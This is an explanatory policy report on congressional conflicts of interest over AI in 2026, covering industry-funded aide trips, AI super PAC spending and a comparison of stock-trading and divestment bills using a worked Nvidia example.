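Congressional aides often know more about the details of a bill than the members they work for, so companies try to reach them too. In June 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen aides had flown to Austin, Texas, to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The aides included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI group and of an important AI subcommittee. The companies were lobbying for preemption.

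The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit founded by two Democratic fundraising consultants, has organized similar tours. Sludge (2026) reported in July that Google and Amazon provide part of the group's funding, and that over the past year it had flown aides to visit companies including Google, Meta, Amazon and Palantir. On these trips, which the group calls "educational", company policy executives brief the guests, who include committee lawyers and chiefs of staff working on AI bills.

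An aide who has seen a data center can probably write a better bill about one. But the companies that teach aides have a financial interest in the legislation, and an aide who hears mostly from companies may come to see their objections as common sense.

If the trips have an effect, it should appear in the technical parts of bills, such as definitions, exemptions and deadlines, and in the work of offices that sent staff. The effect wouldn't depend on what the member owns. Even an aide who must sell a large Nvidia holding under Senate rules could come back from a tour with a better opinion of the company.

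So far there is no public evidence that either program changed a bill. Six days before Shaw's report appeared, the co-chairs of the Democrats' commission rejected the June draft, which included three years of preemption. Comparing draft bills from before and after the trips would be more useful than listing who went.

### Campaign groups for and against regulation

By February 2026, technology leaders including Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had put $50 million into the super PAC Leading the Future. It supports candidates who favor lighter regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

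By the end of June, the two biggest AI political action committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates, an average of about $1.1 million each, according to a CNBC report reproduced in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The groups had raised more than $200 million, so they still had most of their money to spend before November.

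Super PAC spending can influence members who receive none of it. A representative who sees a super PAC spend $1 million against a colleague may decide to avoid the subject of AI. Because there are large groups on both sides, a vote for or against regulation can attract a well-funded opponent. This gives cautious members a reason to prefer no vote at all, which owning AI stock wouldn't do by itself.

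Campaign pressure should be strongest on members in close races and weakest on those who are retiring, but retiring doesn't change how much a member's stocks are worth to their household. If members become more willing to regulate AI once they no longer face an election, their earlier caution was more likely due to campaign money or voters than to their investments.

Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the ban on state AI laws in 2025, had announced two days earlier that he wouldn't run again. He could take an unpopular position without risking his seat, but several other retiring senators voted with the majority. A proper test of electoral pressure would compare how the same members acted before and after deciding to leave.

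## What each proposed remedy would change

Members' household investments in AI can create conflicts of interest even if they had nothing to do with the lack of a federal AI law. Congress spent much of 2026 arguing over how to restrict these investments. Some proposals would make it harder for members to trade on inside information, but members would still have money at stake in their own decisions. Others would keep members out of decisions that affect their investments without limiting their trading.

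Suppose a representative's household owns $200,000 of Nvidia stock and her committee handles chip exports. If the committee takes up a bill that would lower Nvidia's share price by 5 percent, she has a conflict of interest, because the bill would cost her household $10,000. Suppose she later learns in a closed briefing that the government is about to restrict Nvidia's sales, which would cut the share price by 10 percent. If she sold before the announcement, she would avoid a $20,000 loss and would probably be committing insider trading.

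| Remedy | Her remaining interest in Nvidia | Cost to her of a 5 percent fall | Could she sell after the briefing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster disclosure | $200,000 | $10,000 | Yes, but the public would find out sooner |
| Recusal | $200,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Blind trust | $200,000 until the trustee sells | Up to $10,000 | No, only the trustee could |
| Ban on purchases | $200,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
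| Ban on all trading | $200,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Divestment into a diversified fund | About $16,000 | About $800 | She could sell only the fund |

The last row assumes that she puts the money in an index fund with 8 percent of its assets in Nvidia. Selling after the briefing would usually be illegal under any of these remedies, so the last column shows only whether the remedy itself would hinder the sale.

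### Faster disclosure and recusal

Members have up to 45 days to report a trade. Executives of public companies have two business days to report trades in their own company's stock, and Congress could set the same deadline for its members. If the representative sold after the briefing, the public would know within days. That might deter her, but the report wouldn't show what she knew when she sold, and she would have nothing to report if she never traded.

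Faster disclosure would address conflicts better if it also covered holdings. A monthly list of each member's household investments would let voters see what a member owned when her committee voted, but it would not require her to sell anything. The Senate's ethics manual calls disclosure "the mechanism for monitoring and deterring conflicts", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2026).

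Recusal would stop her from acting on the export bill but still allow her to trade. Her district would lose its vote on the bill, and someone would have to decide which bills affect Nvidia enough to require recusal. The bills that the Congressional Research Service surveyed mostly restrict what members can own or trade, and recusal is not among the approaches it describes.

### Blind trusts

With a blind trust, the representative would hand her stock to an independent trustee and lose the power to trade it. She couldn't sell after the briefing unless she broke the rules and contacted the trustee, so the trust would deal with most of the insider trading problem.

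A blind trust would deal with the conflict much more slowly than selling the stock. A member who puts Nvidia stock into the trust knows she put it there, and the trustee might keep it for years. A rule could make the trustee sell the original assets within six months, but it would then be cheaper for the member to sell the stock herself and buy an index fund.

Members disagree about whether to encourage these trusts. The Congressional Research Service found that some bills would allow or require them, while others would ban them or force members to sell the assets in them. It also asks what a trust costs to set up and how members would pay. A $5,000 annual fee would take 2.5 percent of the representative's $200,000, but only 0.02 percent of a $25 million portfolio.

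### A ban on purchases

Under a purchase ban, the representative would keep her Nvidia stock and her conflict of interest, which would grow if the share price rose. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, now the top Democrat on a Senate subcommittee that handles technology and data privacy, entered the Senate with hundreds of thousands of dollars in technology stocks, including Apple and Microsoft. Shaw and Moore (2026) reported in *GOP Stock Trading Bill Leaves Glaring Conflicts Untouched* that his holdings in those two companies had grown to as much as $5 million each. If the growth came from rising share prices, as they suggest, a purchase ban wouldn't have prevented it.

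The ban would stop members from creating new conflicts of interest by buying stock. It would also stop them from buying on good news before it is public, but they could still sell on bad news before it is public. Those sales may be the bigger worry, since Wei and Zhou found that congressional leaders' sales, but not their purchases, predicted hearings and regulatory actions.

Some purchase bans would also require members to announce sales in advance. A week's notice would keep the representative from selling in time to avoid the loss if the government announced its restrictions within that week, but not if the government's announcement was two weeks away.

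### A ban on all trading

If members could neither buy nor sell stock and didn't have to divest, the representative couldn't use the briefing to trade in her own account, but she also couldn't sell her shares to end her conflict of interest. She could protect the $200,000 from a harmful bill only by opposing it, so the ban could give her a stronger reason to vote in Nvidia's favor than she has now.

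It could also be very expensive for members. If the household had owned $200,000 of Nvidia stock at the October 2026 high and couldn't sell, its shares would have been worth $104,000 at the November low.

Politicians and reporters often call any of these bills a "stock trading ban," including some that would allow members to sell their stocks and some that would require them to. The name doesn't show what would happen to stocks that members already own.

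### Required divestment

Divestment is the only one of the six remedies that would quickly remove most of the representative's conflict. She would sell the Nvidia stock and could put the money in a diversified fund. The export bill would then cost her about $800 instead of $10,000, and gains at other companies might offset that loss.

It would also make insider trading harder, because she would have no individual stocks to trade, but she could still use secrets that affect the whole market. Someone who knew in advance that President Trump would pause his tariffs on 9 April 2025 could have put $200,000 into an S&P 500 fund that morning and gained roughly $20,000 by the end of the day. This purchase would attract less attention than buying Nvidia stock, because it wouldn't require a transaction report.

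Tahoun and van Lent's finding about House members who sold their financial stocks before the 2008 rescue is some evidence that selling would change how members vote. But those members chose to sell, so they may have differed from those who kept theirs.

### The Restore Trust in Congress Act

The leading divestment bill, the *Restore Trust in Congress Act*, has two nearly identical versions. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, introduced the House version in 2025. Senators Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Senate version in January 2026.

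The bill would ban members, their spouses and their dependent children from owning or trading individual stocks. Current members would have 180 days to sell after the bill became law, and new members would have 90 days after taking office. Someone who inherited stock or acquired it through marriage would also have 90 days. Members would also have to sell stocks held in blind trusts.

A member who broke the rules would pay 10 percent of the investment's value and give up any profit from an illegal trade. If the representative refused to sell her Nvidia stock, she would owe $20,000. The bill doesn't specify whether she would owe it again if she still refused, so a wealthy member might choose to pay the penalty and keep the stock.

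The House version began as a bipartisan compromise. The compromise fell apart when Democratic leaders demanded that any ban also cover the president and vice president, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). Democrats then backed a separate bill that would cover both, the Restore Trust in Government Act. The version they offered as an amendment in July gave officials the same 180 days to sell, according to the House Rules Committee (2026).

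A third divestment bill, the HONEST Act from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would also cover the president and vice president. A Senate committee sent it to the full chamber in December 2025, but it hasn't had a floor vote. A member would owe a month's pay or 10 percent of each investment she failed to sell, whichever is greater. The representative's monthly pay is $14,500, so she would owe the 10 percent, or $20,000, under this bill too.

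### The Stop Insider Trading Act

House Republican leaders chose a weaker bill. In January 2026, Representative Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced the Stop Insider Trading Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 7008*, 2026). It would ban members' households from buying stock in publicly traded companies but let them keep what they already own. Members would have to give seven to fourteen days' public notice before a sale. Households could also use dividends from a stock to buy more of it.

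The notice would have to state the number of shares for sale, which would reveal more than the value ranges in current transaction reports. But the bill doesn't limit how often members can file and withdraw notices. A member could file a new one every week and nearly always be free to sell.

Breaking the rules would cost $2,000 or 10 percent of the transaction, whichever is greater, plus any net gain. For example, a member who illegally bought $200,000 of Nvidia stock would have to sell it. If it had risen to $260,000 by then, the member would owe $20,000 plus the $60,000 gain.

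In his office's *House Passes Steil's Congressional Stock Trading Ban* (2026), Rep. Bryan Steil said that the bill "ensures no lawmaker can profit off of insider information". That overstates its effect, because a member could still sell on secret bad news that was more than a week away, or buy shares in a private company. In the Committee on House Administration's *Stop Insider Trading Act* (2026), the committee's Democrats called the bill "nothing more than an enhanced disclosure regime". That understates its effect, because the bill would also stop members from buying Nvidia stock.

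The same Democrats said the bill would have allowed the stock sales that some senators made after a classified briefing on COVID-19 in early 2020. That is true, but the senators would have had to give a week's notice, when share prices were about to fall very quickly. Prosecutors investigated the sales and brought no charges.

Shaw and Moore reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the bill a "fig leaf" and asked Republican leaders to bring up divestment bills instead. The Revolving Door Project, which favors a ban on ownership, and CREW, which favors a ban on trading, also want more than the bill offers.

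### The votes in July and September

Before the bill reached the House floor, Republicans added a requirement that voters show photo ID in federal elections. Democrats called this a "poison pill". The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 7008* (2026) records that the committee voted 8 to 4 against letting the House vote on replacing the bill with the Restore Trust in Congress Act. The House also could not vote on amendments to cover private companies or the president.

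The House passed the bill 232 to 198 on 22 July. Every Republican who voted supported it, as did 13 Democrats, several of whom faced close elections. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who opposed the bill, said it was hard for members in tough races to vote against anything called a stock trading ban.

On 30 September, senators voted 53 to 47 in favor of beginning debate on the bill, seven votes short of the 60 it needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades* (2026) reported that the vote split along party lines. Democrats objected to the voter ID rules and the weakness of the stock rules, so the vote doesn't show how many senators would support a stricter bill without the voter ID rules. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026), members of both parties acknowledged that the bill would still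 let lawmakers profit from stock sales.

### The December bill and the promise for January

Republicans tried again after losing the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a House vote on a narrower bill that applied only to Congress and let members keep their stocks. He withdrew it on 1 December because some Republicans agreed with Democrats that it was too weak. The next day, Political Wire's *GOP Leaders Mull Tougher Stock-Trading Bill* (2026) quoted a Politico report that a group of Republicans had "frozen the floor" and that leaders were discussing a new bill to satisfy them.

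Steil introduced that bill on 4 December. It adds the president, the vice president and Supreme Court justices, along with their spouses and dependent children. But Political Wire's *New GOP Stock Trading Bill Covers President and Justices* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that Republicans had not toughened the other parts that critics disliked. ABC News describes the bill as banning purchases and requiring at least seven days' notice of sales. On that description, it would not ban sales or require divestment, so the representative could keep her $200,000 of Nvidia stock.

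As of 5 December, the House had not voted on the bill, but Republican leaders expected a vote the following week. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican who wanted it to cover all three branches of government, said he would support it. The Senate would also have to pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January, or its supporters would have to start again.

| Bill | Stocks that members already own | Covers the president? | Status on 5 December 2026 |
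|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Insider Trading Act | May keep, and sell with notice | No | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
| Steil's December bill | May keep, and sell with notice | Yes | House vote expected the following week |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act | Must sell | No | No floor vote |
| Restore Trust in Government Act | Must sell | Yes | No floor vote |
| HONEST Act | Must sell | Yes | Cleared a Senate committee, no floor vote |

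Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, is expected to become speaker in January 2027. He promised that House Democrats would then pass "a comprehensive stock trading ban" for both chambers, and ABC News reports that he also wants to cover the executive branch. He didn't specify whether members would have to sell stocks they already own, but Democrats backed divestment in July, so their new bill will probably require it. Even if the House passes the bill, it would have to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

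### The cost of entering office

Republicans on the House Administration Committee say their purchase ban strikes a balance and wouldn't discourage people "from all backgrounds" from running for Congress. A divestment rule could discourage some of them. If the representative paid $50,000 years ago for her $200,000 of Nvidia stock, selling it would produce a taxable gain of $150,000. At a rate of 15 percent, she would owe $22,500 in tax.

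The Restore Trust in Congress Act deals with much of this cost through certificates of divestiture, which executive officials already use. A person who has to sell because of an ethics rule can promptly put the money into Treasury bonds or an approved diversified fund and postpone the tax until they sell the new investment. The representative would have to give up her Nvidia stock, but she wouldn't have to pay the $22,500 right away.

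Founders and early employees of private companies would have more trouble selling, because they may not find a buyer within 90 days. The ethics committees could give them extra time if a stake was hard to sell or a contract prevented a sale. The bill doesn't limit how long an extension could last, so some of these conflicts could continue for years.

### Spouses and their careers

Forcing a member's spouse to sell stocks can seem unfair, especially if the couple keep their money separate. The spouse hasn't run for office and may have owned the stocks before the marriage. But leaving spouses out would make a ban very easy to avoid, because a member could move stocks into the spouse's name. The ban would also miss the largest portfolio in Sludge's count, which Moore and Shaw attribute to Paul Pelosi, and all the AI stocks they attribute to Ro Khanna's wife.

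The main bills make exceptions for spouses' jobs. Under the Restore Trust in Congress Act, a spouse who works as a broker could still trade clients' stocks, and a spouse could keep stock received as pay. A member married to an Nvidia engineer could therefore have $2 million of Nvidia stock in the household, which would be a much larger conflict than the representative's.

The Stop Insider Trading Act has a looser exception that would let a spouse buy stock "in furtherance of any fiduciary or occupational obligations", even if the spouse would own it. A spouse who runs an investment firm might argue that this covers the firm's purchases. Committee Democrats proposed closing a related gap that would let spouses buy stock for other people, but Republicans voted the proposal down.

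### Private companies and sector funds

The Stop Insider Trading Act wouldn't apply to stock in private companies, including many AI start-ups. Democrats on the House Administration Committee cite the example of Lisa McClain's spouse, who bought up to $250,000 of xAI stock. The bill would have allowed the purchase because xAI was private at the time. McClain has denied insider trading, according to a January 2026 MLive report that the Democrats cite.

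The Restore Trust in Congress Act covers private companies but exempts small businesses. The exemption makes sense for a family restaurant or farm, but some AI start-ups might also qualify, because federal size limits vary by industry and can allow hundreds of employees. A stake in such a start-up could create a more direct conflict than the representative's Nvidia stock, because the start-up would have far fewer owners than Nvidia.

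The two bills also treat funds differently. Under the Restore Trust in Congress Act, members couldn't own a fund that has a stated policy of concentrating on one industry, so a household would have to sell a semiconductor fund. The exemption also covers only funds that trade on a stock exchange. Read literally, that could exclude ordinary mutual funds, which investors buy from the fund company, though the ethics committees could issue guidance to clarify this.

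The Stop Insider Trading Act uses the disclosure law's exemption for funds. That law already lets households trade widely held semiconductor funds without reporting the trades, so the bill would probably let them keep buying such funds. The wording isn't entirely clear, because another clause refers to a diversification requirement. If sector funds are exempt, the representative could own $200,000 of Nvidia stock and still buy $200,000 of a fund that invests heavily in Nvidia.

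### Enforcement

All the bills rely heavily on the House and Senate ethics committees, whose members would have to fine their own colleagues. The House committee's record on late fees gives some reason to doubt it would fine them consistently. The House Administration Committee cites testimony that no member has ever been prosecuted under the STOCK Act, though Chris Collins went to prison for insider trading under other laws.

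A ban on owning stocks would be much easier to enforce than the law against insider trading. A prosecutor who accuses a representative of insider trading has to prove what she knew and why she sold. Under an ownership ban, an ethics official would only have to find Nvidia stock on her disclosure form. A purchase ban would be almost as easy to enforce, because the official would only have to check when she bought the stock.

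The fines would be much larger than the current $200 late fee, and members couldn't pay them from office budgets or campaign funds. The Restore Trust in Congress Act would also require the ethics committees to publish each fine and the reason for it, which would make favoritism easier to spot. But the published list would omit cases in which a committee issued no fine.

### Which of the 105 households' holdings would have ended

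The Stop Insider Trading Act wouldn't have required any of the 105 households to sell the AI investments they already owned. Steil's December bill, as ABC News described it, wouldn't have either. If the purchase ban had been in force since the start of 2025, some households might never have joined the list, and others would own less. For example, the ban would have covered Paul Pelosi's 2026 purchases of $1.3 million to $2.6 million in AI stocks, unless an exception applied.

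The Restore Trust in Congress Act would have made most of the households sell. If it had become law in September 2025, members then in office would have had until about March 2026 to sell, six months before Sludge published its count. The exemptions would have mattered most for trusts and start-ups.

| Household | Likely effect of the Restore Trust in Congress Act |
|---|---|
| Nancy Pelosi | Would have had to sell its AI stocks |
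| Josh Gottheimer | Would have had to sell, even though a third party manages the investments |
| Gil Cisneros | Would have had to sell any AI stocks it still owned |
| Kevin Hern | Would have had to sell stocks and any AI-focused fund that the household owned |
| Lisa McClain | Would have had to sell its xAI stock, but might have kept stakes in smaller start-ups |
| Ro Khanna | Might have kept stocks in family trusts |
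| April McClain Delaney | Might have kept its interest in Zephyr AI |
| Anna Paulina Luna | Might have kept its stake in Nokturnal AI as a small business |

Khanna's household is the largest uncertain case. The ethics committee could exempt a family trust if a relative set it up and nobody in the member's household had put investments into it or had any authority over the trustee. Khanna has said his father-in-law set up the trusts. If the trusts met the other conditions, the household might keep $3.4 million to $8.4 million of AI stocks, or about 3 to 5 percent of Sludge's September total. The Stop Insider Trading Act might let the same trusts keep buying, because it exempts a trust if the household has no authority over the trustee and the trustee isn't the member's spouse, child, parent or sibling.

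The HONEST Act might apply to these trusts. The Congressional Research Service says the bill covers investments held through a trust, and doesn't list family trusts among the exemptions. It does list small businesses as exempt, so Luna's household might still be allowed to keep its stake.

The largest portfolio will drop out of the count when Nancy Pelosi retires in January 2027, with or without a new law. Even if Congress passed the Restore Trust in Congress Act in December 2026, she would leave office months before the deadline to sell.
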